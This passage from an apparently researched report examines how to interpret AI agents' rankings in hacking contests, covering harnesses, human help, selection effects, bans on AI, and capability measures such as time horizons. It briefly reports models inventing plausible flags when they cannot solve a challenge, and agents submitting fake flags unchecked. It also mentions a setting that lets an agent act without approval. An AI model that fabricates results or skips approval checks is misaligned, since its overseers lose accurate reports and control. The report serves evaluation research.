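| Proprietary assistant | 4,900 (12 solves) | 4,300 (10) | 1,100 (3) |
| Claude Code | 4,600 (11) | 3,500 (8) | 1,100 (3) |
| NYU agent | 3,000 (7) | 1,400 (4) | 1,100 (3) |
| Cybench agent | 900 (3) | 600 (2) | 300 (1) |

(The study also gives 4,300 as the NYU agent's best score, but its seven solves add up to 3,000.)

The best run would have come second on the human scoreboard. It reached its score in about four hours, with the running times for each challenge added together, and cost about $95. With Haiku, the same harness scored 1,100.

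Tang and colleagues' results suggest that the harness mattered about as much as the model, although they conclude that the model is the main bottleneck. The share of challenges solved ranged from 15% to 49% across the three models, averaged over harnesses, and from 12% to 49% across the four harnesses, averaged over models. The harness's effect also depended on the model. With Sonnet, the choice of harness changed the score by up to 4,000 points, while with Haiku three of the four harnesses scored exactly the same.

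The two harnesses built for hacking contests did worst. They limited the model to custom commands, such as a special one for reading files, or to a fixed set of tools. The NYU agent solved no web challenges because its network tool couldn't hold a back-and-forth session with a website. Claude Code and the proprietary assistant let the model type ordinary commands into a terminal and install whatever was missing. The proprietary assistant's developers think models handle ordinary commands better because their training data contains many examples of them.

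Spending more didn't reliably help. Judging by the average cost per challenge, the proprietary assistant's run with Opus cost about $420, more than four times the $95 for its run with Sonnet, and scored 600 points less. Even in the Sonnet run, most of the money probably went to failed challenges. An agent could spend up to $18 on a challenge over three attempts, so five failures at that limit would cost $90 and leave about $5 for all twelve solves. If so, the run would have earned nearly the same score on a much smaller budget.

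Second place was the result for only the best of twelve agent combinations. The published solve rates imply that 43 human teams solved an average of 4.3 challenges each. Seven of the twelve combinations solved fewer than that average.

### Where people and agents differed

Tang and colleagues found that the challenges people struggled with were not always the ones that stopped the agents. Five of the 17 show the differences:

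| Challenge | Human teams that solved it | Agent combinations that solved it |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 44% | 92% |
| Cryptography, second challenge | 51% | 75% |
| Web, second challenge | 5% | 33% |
| Cryptography, first challenge | 63% | 33% |
| Reverse engineering, second challenge | 35% | 25% |

Agents did best on tasks they could solve by writing and running a program. They had more trouble with tasks that needed several tools or a long exchange with a running system.

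Some of the differences are smaller than the study makes them look. It reports that agents lead by 55.62 percentage points in the "other" category, but that figure is the sum of the gaps on five challenges, and the average gap is 11 points. It describes reverse engineering as a human strength based on three challenges with an average gap of 3.5 points. With twelve agent combinations, one more solve raises the agents' solve rate on a challenge by 8.3 points.

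The agent solve rates also combine strong and weak entries. Only four combinations solved the first cryptography challenge, but these included the three highest-scoring ones. An evaluator who looked only at the 33% solve rate might think that people had an advantage over even the best agents on that challenge.

The best agent solved twelve challenges, including every one that any other agent solved. Human teams collectively solved the same twelve and two more, each solved by only one team. Nobody solved the remaining three during the contest.

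### How much the people did

The amount of human work behind an "AI team" varies widely. *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a researcher who started a script and left during the AI vs. Humans contest. In other entries, a person read the agents' output and redirected them throughout the contest.

| What people did during the contest | Example |
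|---|---|
| Started the agents and left them alone | Anthropic in AI vs. Humans; Qiushi at BearcatCTF |
| Supervised, and could interrupt at any time | CAI in AI vs. Humans |
| Moved between agents and steered some of them | Include Security's player at BSidesSF |
| Coached an agent past particular obstacles | The proprietary assistant, in a later test by Tang and colleagues |
| Carried information between the challenge and a chat window | Anthropic for part of picoCTF |

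Petrov and Volkov call the agents in AI vs. Humans "fully autonomous", but *CAI* describes the CAI agent's setup as mostly autonomous, with minimal human supervision. An operator could press two keys to interrupt the agent and give it advice. The developers don't say how often anyone did so in that contest.

After their main test, Tang and colleagues asked the developers of the proprietary assistant to rerun it on the five challenges it had failed, this time with a person guiding it. It solved two more, which raised its score from 4,900 to 5,700 and would have put it first.

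One of these was a reverse engineering challenge that only one human team had solved. The program opened a window for entering a password, but the agent's machine had no display, and the agent had used up its budget trying to make the program start. An experienced person told it to read the code instead, gave it a list of common passwords that a firewall had blocked, and suggested looking at more of the program. The agent then worked out that it had to reproduce thousands of calls to a random number function, and did so.

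The person gave three short prompts and the agent did nearly all the work, but a scoreboard would show the same result if the agent had solved the challenge alone. The first place is also less impressive than it looks, because the developers knew which challenges had failed and could read the logs before trying again. The human teams didn't get that opportunity.

A 2025 contest at CSAW, a student-run security event, recorded how much human help its AI entries had. Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, sort the entries into three levels. In human-in-the-loop entries, a person talked to a model and ran the tools. In hybrid entries, agents did much of the work and people stepped in when the agents got stuck. In autonomous entries, agents chose and executed every step.

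| Level of help | Teams | Average solves, of 16 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | 17 | 2.7 | 1–8 |
| Autonomous | 2 | 5.5 | 5–6 |
| Hybrid | 3 | 7.7 | 5–9 |

The teams in which people did the most had the lowest average. But teams chose their own level of human involvement, and those able to build an agent probably knew more about security and programming, so Xi and colleagues warn against concluding that human involvement caused the lower average. Groups of two and three teams are also very small, and the best human-in-the-loop team solved more than either autonomous team.

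A person's presence also does not show who did the thinking. Xi and colleagues used a language model to classify 48 conversations from the human-in-the-loop entries, and it labeled 29 of them as cases where the AI had led the problem-solving. Two people checked 15 of the labels and agreed with 12.

The organisers required teams to submit either conversation logs or the agent's record of its actions along with its code. These records showed that some entries were less autonomous than their teams had claimed. In one, a user had named the two weaknesses in the challenge and told the agent how to use a key it would find. The organisers voided such entries even if the flag was correct, which would have been enough in an ordinary contest.

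### Development hours

CAI took far more development work than the entry called "imperturbable" but ranked only slightly higher in AI vs. Humans. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their harness, while the person behind "imperturbable" spent 17 hours, mostly adapting two existing agents and adjusting their prompts. The adjusted prompts told the model to inspect a task carefully before choosing a strategy, not to guess flags from their meaning, and to use tools that are easier for language models. Both entries solved 19 of 20 challenges, and CAI ranked 13 places higher only because of the tie-break on time.

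Palisade's off-the-shelf Claude Code entry needed even less harness work and finished one place behind CAI. The contest may have been too easy to show how much CAI's extra work helped. In Cyber Apocalypse, however, CAI solved four times as many challenges as Palisade's entry. The 500 hours also went into a general security tool, not just preparation for one contest.

CAI's developers also tested how the choice of model affected results. They ran seven models on 23 older challenges, using the same simple harness with a single tool for running commands. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 11, and the smallest model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, solved 8.

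The name CAI covers more than one version of the system. By the end of 2025, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had described a version built on the company's own model, alias1. It switches to a more expensive model for a few steps when measures of its uncertainty cross a threshold. A change in CAI's rank during the year could therefore come from a different model, a better harness or a different contest.

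### Parallel agents, repeated attempts and money

Besides making an entry faster, running several copies of an agent can give each challenge more than one attempt. If an agent has probability *p* of solving a challenge in one attempt, and *n* attempts are independent, then:

**chance of at least one solve = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

An agent that succeeds on 20% of attempts has a 49% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and an 89% chance in ten. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues point out that some challenges in Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 took up to 30 attempts. With 30 attempts, a 5% chance per attempt becomes 79%. These figures assume that attempts are independent. Real attempts are less so, because a model that misses a flaw on the first try will often miss it again.

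The AI teams in AI vs. Humans don't seem to have competed with equal numbers of agents. Hack The Box discusses the event as though each AI team was limited to one agent, but Anthropic ran several copies of Claude at once. Anthropic suggests that running one copy for each of the 20 challenges might have been faster still.

By 2026, running agents in parallel could decide which teams took the top places. At BSidesSF, the player from Include Security used a $100-a-month subscription, opened a terminal for each challenge and told Claude Code to solve it. With occasional steering, Claude Code solved almost every challenge, but the player did not finish in the top ten. The leading teams had software that checked for new challenges, started several agents on each one and submitted flags automatically.

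The winners ran different models side by side. GPT-5.4-mini was quick on easy challenges, while Claude Opus 4.6 was slower but reasoned more deeply. A coordinating model passed discoveries between them and prompted any agent that seemed stuck. Since 16 teams solved everything, speed decided the order among them, and a team could get faster by using more agents and faster computers. Rising from 16th to first would therefore have shown that an entry had better infrastructure, not that it could solve harder problems.

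AI work is cheap compared with human work, but some published savings are exaggerated. *CAI* compares the agent with people on 54 exercises and reports a cost of $109 against $17,218, a ratio of 156. The human figure multiplies elapsed time by an hourly wage of about $49. For some exercises, that is the time that passed before anyone on the Hack The Box platform solved them. One "very easy" challenge, which the agent solved in 19 seconds, counts as almost five days of paid human work, but it is more likely that nobody had submitted the flag yet than that someone spent all that time working on it.

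Three such challenges account for 64% of the human time in the comparison. Without them, the ratio falls from 156 to about 57. The developers also picked the best combination of model and agent design for each exercise, which also favours CAI.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin et al., 2026) reports a smaller cost ratio, with some versions of the ARTEMIS agent costing $18 an hour and professional testers costing $60. The harness mattered in that study too. ARTEMIS performed about as well as the strongest human participants, but existing harnesses did worse than most of the humans.

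### Why "the best AI team" flatters

When several AI teams enter a contest, the headline usually gives the rank of the best one. The best of several results looks good even if the teams are ordinary. If *k* agents were random draws from the field, then on average:

**expected position of the best agent = 1 ÷ (k + 1)**

The reason is that *k* agents placed at random on the scoreboard divide it into *k* + 1 gaps of equal average length. The best agent is therefore expected to finish 1/(*k* + 1) of the way down from first place. That is 50% for a single average agent, 20% for the best of four, and 12.5% for the best of seven.

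The best of the seven agents in AI vs. Humans finished in the top 5.0%. The best of seven random teams would finish in the top 12.5% on average, but it would reach the top 5% about 30% of the time, so luck could explain the agents' result. Among scoring teams, CAI's 12.7% is almost exactly what chance would produce.

The median agent is a better test because picking the winner doesn't affect it:

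| | AI vs. Humans, 7 agents | Cyber Apocalypse, 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Best, expected by chance | 12.5% | 20% |
| Best, actual, of registered teams | 5.0% | 10.6% |
| Best, actual, of scoring teams | 12.7% | 21.5% |
| Median, expected by chance | 50% | 50% |
| Median, actual, of registered teams | 8.2% | 33.5% |
| Median, actual, of scoring teams | 20.9% | 68.2% |

In AI vs. Humans, the median agent came 33rd of 403, so singling out the best team can't explain the agents' success. Even the lowest-ranked of the seven agents came 66th. Seven teams picked at random would all finish that high about once in 300,000 contests, or once in 450 if only teams that scored are counted. Some sources list an eighth AI team, which would hardly change the median.

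These odds make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the agents weren't independent. At least two of them used Claude Code, so one good model could have improved several results. Developers who expected to do badly may also have chosen not to enter. But even with these problems, the seven results don't look like those of ordinary teams from this field.

The results of the four Cyber Apocalypse agents support a different conclusion. If four registered teams were picked at random, there would be a 36% chance that the best of them finished in the top 10.6%. The agents' median finish, in the top 33.5%, was better than average among registered teams but well below average among teams that scored. At least when only scoring teams are counted, the results don't show that AI agents as a group beat typical human teams. They are also weak evidence about AI agents in general, since three of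 the four were Palisade's own, including the one whose harness couldn't properly reach most of the challenges.

An attacker who can test several agents and keep the strongest will get something close to the best result. A company that buys one agent without comparing it with others should expect something closer to the median.

### Choosing which contests to report

The same calculation applies when one agent enters several contests and its developer publishes only the best finish. An ordinary team that enters seven contests would be expected to reach the top 12.5% in one of them.

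Anthropic published all seven of Claude's contest results from the first half of 2025. Claude's best finish was in the top 3%, in picoCTF, but its median finish was in the top 36%. If the company had reported only picoCTF, readers wouldn't have known about the two contests in which Claude solved nothing.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues don't say whether the five contests they present were the only ones CAI entered in 2025. The five do include weaker results, such as the one from Cyber Apocalypse.

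Published results can also favor successes without any developer hiding a failure. Qiushi's account of BearcatCTF describes the first real-world deployment of that team of agents, so there were no earlier failures to leave out. But many people now enter agents in contests, and a builder whose agent places poorly has less reason to write about it.

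## Human teams that also use AI

By 2026, many of the teams competing against an AI entry were running their own agents. A percentile from a 2026 contest therefore ranks the entry against a mix of unaided people, people using a chatbot, and people supervising agents that may be as good as the entry.

Suppose an AI entry solves 15 of 20 challenges in a contest with 1,000 teams, and 40 teams solve more. It comes 41st, in the top 4.1%. A year later, 200 of the other teams run the same agent and each solve one more challenge by hand. If the AI entry solves 15 again, it comes 201st at best, in the top 20.1%, even though it is as capable as before.

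Some human competitors in 2025 also used AI. At that year's BSidesSF contest, a player from Include Security saw that almost half the players in the room had ChatGPT open. At the time, ChatGPT could solve the easy challenges, which left people more time for the valuable ones it couldn't solve.

### Six years of picoCTF

The longest record of the change comes from picoCTF. Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Skill or Shortcut?*, used the platform's logs to compare the annual contests from 2021 to 2026. They work at Carnegie Mellon, which runs the contest. Their main comparison covers the teams in 6th to 50th place, a group of committed competitors just below the very best:

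| Year | Hard challenges solved by 6th to 50th place | Points between 1st and 50th place | Teams that finished within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 71% | 5,150 | 0% |
| 2022 | 92% | 1,000 | 0% |
| 2023 | 79% | 1,800 | 4% |
| 2024 | 88% | 1,500 | 6% |
| 2025 | 81% | 1,500 | 0% |
| 2026 | 100% | 0 | 18% |

In 2026 all of the top 50 teams solved every challenge, so only time separated them. One team finished in under eight hours. The contest lasted 14 days until 2024 and 10 days in 2025 and 2026, so these teams solved more with less time available. An AI entry with a perfect score could have placed anywhere from first to 50th, or lower if other teams also had full marks.

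Ordinary teams improved too. The average solve rate on hard challenges across the field rose from 5–7% in earlier years to over 18%. Half of the US school teams solved at least one hard challenge, up from about a fifth in 2025. Among active first-time players, the share rose from 20–26% in 2021, 2023 and 2024 to nearly half in 2026.

Kearns and colleagues also report that the median hard challenge was first solved 5 minutes after the contest opened, compared with about 40 minutes in 2024 and 2025. That figure is less informative about the field because it depends only on the fastest team for each challenge. A few automated teams could produce it even if nobody else had changed how they played.

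The logs record solves and times but not which tools people used, so Kearns and colleagues infer that AI was the main cause. They consider three other explanations:

- **Easier challenges.** They say that they kept the difficulty stable. This rests on the organisers' own judgement, since the contest uses new challenges each year.
- **Leaked flags.** Leaks usually produce a late cluster of solves among weaker teams, whereas the fast solves of 2026 began as soon as the contest opened. This is their most convincing reply.
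- **More talented entrants.** They argue that a stronger field would have raised everyone's results, whereas returning players lost ground. But the ground they lost was in percentiles, and a wave of strong newcomers would have pushed returning players down in just that way.

Talent is still an unlikely explanation, because the share of school teams solving a hard challenge more than doubled within one year.

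A change in who took part could account for some of the rise. Kearns and colleagues count 2,978 teams in 2026, while Anthropic counted 10,460 in 2025. The two sources may define a team differently. But if thousands of casual teams stayed away, the average solve rate would have gone up without anyone getting better. A smaller field couldn't explain the tie at the top, since it should make 50th place easier to reach.

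Some players did use agents. Several wrote to the organisers to contest their disqualification, explaining that their agents had found fake flags in online repositories and submitted them unchecked. The logs also show automated port scans and wrong answers arriving faster than a person could type them. Kearns and colleagues call this part of their evidence preliminary, and it covers only a small part of the field.

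### Returning players

Returning players in the same record appear to be learning less. Of those whose second contest was in 2022, 84% improved their percentile, compared with only 41% of those whose second contest came after 2023.

The groups contain 800 and 3,824 players, so chance can't explain a gap of 43 points. Kearns and colleagues suggest that some returning players relied on AI and learned less. They also note that the later group may include more casual players, and that keeping one's place is harder when everyone else improves.

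The last of these could explain a lot. Even a player who learned as much between contests as earlier players did would fall in the ranking if newcomers arrived with agents. The baseline is also weak, because all 800 players in the earlier group went from the 2021 contest to the 2022 one. Kearns and colleagues excluded 2022 from another comparison because an expanded beginner track had changed that year's results. The fall from 84% to 41% is good evidence that percentiles from different years don't mean the same thing, but it doesn't help much in judging whether players became less skilled.

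Human teams' use of AI also affects how to interpret Claude's finish in the top 3% of picoCTF 2025. Claude missed nine of the 41 challenges, and a similar score would probably have earned a lower percentile a year later.

### BSidesSF 2026

BSidesSF had 16 perfect scores in March 2026. A year earlier, only the winner had come close to one. Include Security says the increase wasn't due to much easier challenges.

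Its player guessed that they would have finished about 75th without a language model. That would have been the top 10.9% of the 688 teams on CTFtime's published scoreboard, and the team in that place had 54% of the maximum score. If the guess is right, an unaided player good enough for fifth place one year would have just missed the top tenth the next.

Nobody can check the guess, because the player did use AI in 2026, when Include Security's team came 17th. One person's estimate is weak evidence for the exact size of the drop, but the 16 teams above all had full scores, so there is no doubt that the team would have placed lower without AI.

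Using an agent didn't guarantee a high place. A team called "--dangerously-skip-permissions", after the setting that lets Claude Code act without asking for approval, came 112th. "claude code" came 143rd and "crazy-llmbot" came 226th. The names may be jokes, but if they describe how those teams played, teams using agents finished everywhere from the top few places to the top third, and a new AI entry would have been competing against many other teams using agents.

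### Declared agents at a business contest

Hack The Box's 2026 contest for companies had separate accounts for AI agents, which gives a rare count of the teams that openly used agents. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* lists 93 agent accounts in 54 teams. Seventeen of these teams finished in the top 25 (68% of those places), and another 16 finished between 26th and 100th (21% of those places).

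The contest can't show that agents raised teams' rankings. Teams that would have finished near the top anyway may have been quicker to adopt agents. Hack The Box itself warns that the association between using agents and ranking higher doesn't prove that agents caused the results.

The accounts are also a poor measure of how much AI a team used. Only 46 of the 93 were active, so some of the 17 leading teams may have registered an agent that did nothing. Together, the agent accounts submitted 4.2% of the flags and earned 4.6% of the points. On the other hand, an employee who ran an agent on a laptop and submitted the flag from a personal account would count as an unaided human.

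Fifteen teams solved every challenge, up from three in 2025. Only eight of the top 25 teams had no agent account, so at least seven of those 15 had one. Up to eight may have solved every challenge without a declared agent.

Hack The Box could use its records to rank the teams again without the flags that agents submitted. If the 17 teams kept their places, the agents' solves would not explain the teams' success. The new ranking would still not account for any help that an agent gave a person who then submitted the flag. A better test would assign agents to teams at random. NeuroGrid had a separate human field, but it didn't assign agents at random either.

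### What an open scoreboard still measures

Players disagree about whether a high place in an open contest still shows skill. *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), an essay by a player who had won Australia's largest contest several times, argues that it mostly doesn't. The essay says that after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, agents could solve almost every medium challenge and some hard ones. A team could leave agents running for the first hour and then look only at the unsolved challenges. The scoreboard came to measure how well a team ran its agents and how many it could afford, as well as its knowledge of security. Debono likewise writes that such a leaderboard increasingly measures "token budget rather than skill".

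Include Security's player finished 17th at BSidesSF on a $100-a-month subscription, whose weekly allowance barely lasted through the contest. A large budget mattered there for the ranking among teams that could solve every challenge, but an experienced player could reach the top tenth cheaply.

*CTFs and AI* (2026), by an organiser of the Ph0wn contest, reports that fewer than 30% of the players who answered its feedback form had a paid AI account. At Insomni'hack, a more competitive event, nearly all the teams seemed to have one. The organiser had not heard of any team buying a subscription just for a contest; people mostly reused one from work or a friend.

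Ph0wn's players also got very different results from AI. One team reported that AI had solved a challenge entirely automatically, while three others said it hadn't helped at all on the same challenge. This suggests that setup and guidance still made a difference, although the organiser warns that players tend to understate how much AI did for them.

People on the other side of the dispute point to the hardest contests. Include Security says that at hxp and DEF CON, dynamic scoring still lets the challenges AI can't solve decide the winner. The DEF CON final of August 2026 separated its teams clearly. The winning team, Blue Water, scored 578,103 points, 27% more than the runner-up, according to Georgia Tech, which had nine participants on the team.

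That gap doesn't prove that human skill made the difference, because a team with better AI agents might also build up a lead. The final uses the attack-and-defence format, in which points accumulate over three days, so a tie is unlikely whatever tools the teams use. AI was already part of the event in 2025, when a member of Blue Water brought a tool that solved a challenge in record time, according to Georgia Tech.

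*The CTF scene is dead* accepts that AI can't solve everything in such finals but calls this the wrong defence of open contests, because few people reach the finals, and they get there through easier qualifying rounds. If agents can clear those rounds, hard finals don't help anyone interpret the scoreboard that most teams appear on.

The two sides are mostly describing different events, so both can be right. The critics' argument matters more for an AI team's percentile, because published percentiles nearly always come from large open contests.

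According to the essay, several famous teams, including the writer's former team, TheHackersCrew, have stopped playing, play with far fewer people or struggle to reach the top ten. An AI entry gains places when experts stay away and loses places when beginners start using agents, and the final rank shows only the net result. PlaidCTF, where Claude solved nothing in 2025, has stopped running, so nobody can repeat that test with a newer model.

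### Contests that ban AI

The most direct way to make a contest human-only again is to ban AI and disqualify teams that use it. RITSEC, a student-run contest, tried this in April 2026. Its rules let players ask a chatbot to explain a general idea but barred them from giving it the challenge files.

The organisers wrote some challenges to expose agents. In one, a program calculated each character of the flag using numbers far too large to compute. A good player would need 20 to 30 minutes to find the mathematical shortcut, while a language model would find it almost at once. A fast solution wasn't enough to disqualify a team, but it led the organisers to look more closely and ask the team to explain how it solved the challenge.

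Invented flags were the clearest sign that a human team was using AI. When a model can't solve a challenge, it may make up a plausible flag from the theme and the required format, and a careless player will submit it. A player who had worked through the challenge would never arrive at that flag. Most of the disqualifications came from these invented flags.

About 800 teams took part, and the organisers disqualified a little over 100. Of the top 50 teams in CTFtime's world ranking at the time, 36 entered and only eight of those avoided disqualification. As far as the organisers could tell, staff of two AI developers, Anthropic and Z.ai, ran two of the disqualified entries. An evaluator who respects such a ban can't get a rank from the contest.

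The organisers checked roughly the top 50 teams and the leading university teams for violations of the ban, so a team that used an agent and came 300th probably kept its place. The final list on CTFtime (2026) has 663 teams, and a percentile calculated from it would still count an unknown number of teams that used AI.

The checks also led to at least one mistake. Of about 20 appeals, one succeeded, and the team that won it, WombatWarfare, finished fourth. Players split sharply in the CTFtime vote on the contest's weight, with most giving it either close to the maximum of 72 points or close to zero. In the comments, supporters praised the effort to remove automated teams, while critics called the rules vague. Some voters also objected that the organisers were voting on their own event, so the average isn't a reliable measure of opinion on the ban.

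BYUCTF, run by students at Brigham Young University, had to remove teams much further down its table that year. *We Had to Ban 65 Teams to Get a Top 10 Leaderboard* (2026), an account by one of its organisers, says that the first 21 teams were all removed. The team that finished tenth must have been about 75th before the bans. The organiser had expected to remove five to seven of the top 25.

Some of the 65 bans were for sharing flags or for opening a second account to get around limits on wrong answers, rather than for using AI. In most cases, only one member of the team had broken the rules. The organiser also admits that AI use was often hard to prove. Even so, the same set of solves ranked 75th before the checks and tenth after them.

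### Humans-only boards

KalmarCTF took a gentler approach in March 2026, with a separate scoreboard for teams that declared they had made little use of language models. That scoreboard had no prizes, so teams had little reason to lie.

Every voter whose comment CTFtime lists gave the contest 74 points, just under the maximum, and three of them praised the separate board. Their votes and comments don't show how many teams chose that board or whether those teams kept their word.

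UMassCTF (2026) set up a similar "Old Fashioned" division, which also had no prizes and relied on players' honesty. Players could use a chatbot to learn, write scripts and find bugs, but they couldn't hand a whole challenge to an agent. Ranking an AI entry against that division would compare it with people who had some AI help rather than unaided people.

Voluntary boards still let evaluators report two ranks for an AI entry, one within each division, instead of the single rank a shared scoreboard gives, provided both divisions face the same challenges. The human division may not be typical, though, because its members chose it, and teams that care most about winning have a reason to stay in the division with the prizes.

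### On-site finals and graded scoring

Rules are easier to enforce when players meet in person. LakeCTF brought 80 players in ten teams to the Swiss university EPFL for its 2026 final and banned all generative AI. According to EPFL (2026), the teams faced about 20 challenges in eight hours, and their scores ranged from 657 to 1,843 with no ties. Players told the university they enjoyed competing without AI.

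The organisers relied on trust even there. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* says "We won't" about enforcing the rule, because people who play on their own computers could always run a local model. The spread of scores is also weak evidence that the ban worked, since hard challenges or a steep scoring curve could have separated the teams too. A final with ten teams can't replace a large open contest as a source of percentiles, because only the winner is in the top tenth.

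Other organisers accept that teams will use AI, so they try to change what earns points. In Debono's shooting-game challenge, for example, a better bot kept earning more points. Debono judged that the ranking reflected each team's effort well and that teams found varied approaches. But players also spent time exploiting the scoring instead of solving the technical problem, and it isn't clear how to build web, cryptography or binary exploitation challenges in the same way.

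Older formats with continuous scoring also have faults. Debono notes that attack-and-defence contests need a team of several people and reward preparation that AI can now speed up, such as writing software that copies rivals' attacks. In king-of-the-hill contests, where entries compete in repeated rounds, a team that takes longer to find the best solution may never recover the points it missed early.

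Challenges that reward the shortest or fastest program also give graded scores. Debono thinks they are a poor choice because language models are good at improving a program step by step. *CTFs and AI* offers a more hopeful view, saying that AI isn't yet very good at this, though it might improve.

Carnegie Mellon plans to keep picoCTF's global scoreboard but put less weight on it as a sign of what a player has learned. Kearns and colleagues describe classroom contests, where players can see how others work, and challenges that require an explanation as well as a flag. Requiring an explanation is a limited safeguard, since AI can write those too.

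NorthSec, another 2026 contest, asked for disclosure instead. According to *CTFs and AI*, players could report AI use when they submitted a flag, and agents could submit through a separate channel. If players reported honestly, an evaluator could compare an AI entry with unaided human solves on each challenge, without having to classify whole teams as human or AI. But players don't have to tell the truth, and a yes-or-no label doesn't fit a solve in which AI helped a little.

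## Estimating ability from contest records

A team's rank reflects only a small part of the data that a contest produces. Organisers log when each team first opened a challenge and when it submitted the flag. Evaluators can use these records to estimate ability on scales that don't change when thousands of beginners sign up.

### The 50% time horizon

The 50% time horizon is the human working time of tasks that an AI system completes half the time. METR, a research non-profit, introduced it in 2025 for software tasks, and Petrov and Volkov applied it to Cyber Apocalypse. The method assigns each task a human time *t*, then fits a curve to the AI's successes and failures:

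**P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))**

Here *h* is the horizon, and β controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. With a horizon of one hour and β set to 1, the curve gives:

| Human time | 15 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% | 12% | 5% |

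This curve passes 80% at about 23 minutes. Some evaluators report this 80% horizon instead of the 50% horizon, which is always longer for the same system.

A time horizon summarizes results across many tasks, so a one-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works well for an hour and then breaks down. Suppose an agent solves five of ten four-hour challenges. It might have an even chance on each of them, or it might always solve the same five and never the others. Both cases give the same fitted curve, but a second attempt would help only in the first. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues formally that results from many different tasks can't separate how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task from how the tasks differ. Repeated runs on the same tasks can separate these two effects.

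### Human times from Cyber Apocalypse

Petrov and Volkov took their human times from Hack The Box, which measures from when participants first open or download a challenge until they get the flag. For each challenge, they used the median time among participants who solved it. On this measure, the AI agents of March 2025 had a 50% horizon of about one hour.

Petrov and Volkov describe their estimate as an hour of effort by a median participant, but the curve behind it uses only the top 1% of human teams. That is about 40 teams if the 1% is of those that scored, or about 80 if it is of those that registered. The estimate kept the same order of magnitude when they varied the share of top teams treated as experts, but it could still have been 30 minutes with one share and two hours with another.

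Contests record times only for teams that solve a challenge. Suppose 100 teams try a hard challenge, and five solve it in about three hours while the other 95 give up after ten hours. The challenge is then treated as a three-hour task, so an AI system that fails it appears to have a shorter time horizon than it really does. Using times from strong teams reduces this problem because they solve more of the hard challenges, but their times are less representative of ordinary participants.

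The clock also runs during meals, sleep and work on other challenges. If a team downloads every file on Friday and solves a one-hour task on Saturday, its recorded time is about a day. Using the median removes the effect of a few such cases, but not of a habit that most teams share. Long breaks make tasks look harder than they are and so lengthen the AI's estimated horizon.

Team size also matters, because Cyber Apocalypse allowed up to 20 players per team. If three people finish a challenge together in an hour, they may have done three hours of work, but the log records only one hour.

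On the AI side, CAI's developers switched it off after three hours, and Palisade's harness couldn't properly reach most of the servers. Both problems make the estimated horizon too short. Counting breaks is the only one of these errors that clearly makes it too long, but it could be the largest, because one night's sleep adds eight hours. The estimate of one hour could easily be several times too long or too short.

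### Newer horizons

Other estimates from 2025 show how much the result depends on whose solving time sets a task's length. In *Extending Cyber Task Horizons*, Peters (2025) gives a 50% horizon of only six minutes for the best models of mid-2025, based on five sets of tests. Peters (2025) explains in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* that the human time for Cybench's professional-level tasks was that of the first team to solve each one. The fastest team in a strong field needs far less time than a typical team, so this measure makes the tasks look short. Peters also gave each model a single attempt.

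The two estimates differ by a factor of ten, or 3.3 doublings. Peters found that horizons doubled about every five months, so the gap between two methods applied in the same year equaled about 17 months of AI progress.

In 2026, Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, improved the human baseline by working with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a 50% horizon of about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, meaning the models are estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take human experts about three hours.

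The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses 80% horizons, meaning the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) says that experts had been timed completing over a third of its tasks, and that experts estimated the times for the rest. By then the tests were becoming too easy for the strongest models. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, quotes the co-founder of a security firm whose agents had beaten every public benchmark within four weeks.

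The newest estimates come from AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in mid-2026. When AISI raised the token limit on each task from 2.5 million to 50 million, the frontier's 80% time horizon rose from about two hours to about 14 hours.

| Estimate | Success rate | Token limit per task | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov and Volkov, March 2025 agents | 50% | none given | about 1 hour |
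| Peters, mid-2025 models | 50% | none given | 6 minutes |
| Lyptus Research, early 2026 models | 50% | 2 million | about 3 hours |
| AISI, mid-2026 frontier | 80% | 2.5 million | about 2 hours |
| AISI, mid-2026 frontier | 80% | 50 million | about 14 hours |

The rows don't form a single trend, because the tasks, timing and budgets differ. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite that AISI described in May was 12 hours. Even so, Palisade's one-hour figure is clearly out of date as a description of what AI can do. AISI has since tested stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra, but its list of posts up to late October 2026 has no newer horizon.

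### Item response theory

A time horizon needs human times for every task. Item response theory (IRT), which comes from educational testing, needs only a table of which teams solved which challenges. It estimates the skill of the teams and the difficulty of the challenges together. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) describes a common version with two parameters for each challenge:

**P(solve) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))**

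Here θ is the team's skill and *b* is the challenge's difficulty, on the same scale. A team whose skill equals the difficulty has an even chance of solving the challenge. The parameter *a*, called discrimination, measures how well the challenge separates stronger teams from weaker ones. If *a* is 2, a team one unit above the difficulty solves it 88% of the time and a team one unit below solves it 12% of the time. If *a* is 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%. A challenge that depends on guessing its author's idea would probably have a low *a*, because skill helps little.

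The time horizon is a special case of this model in which the time humans take on each task determines its difficulty. In IRT the difficulties are unknown as well, so a computer searches for the skills and difficulties that make the observed results most probable. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) notes that estimating both at once is harder than estimating one when the other is known.

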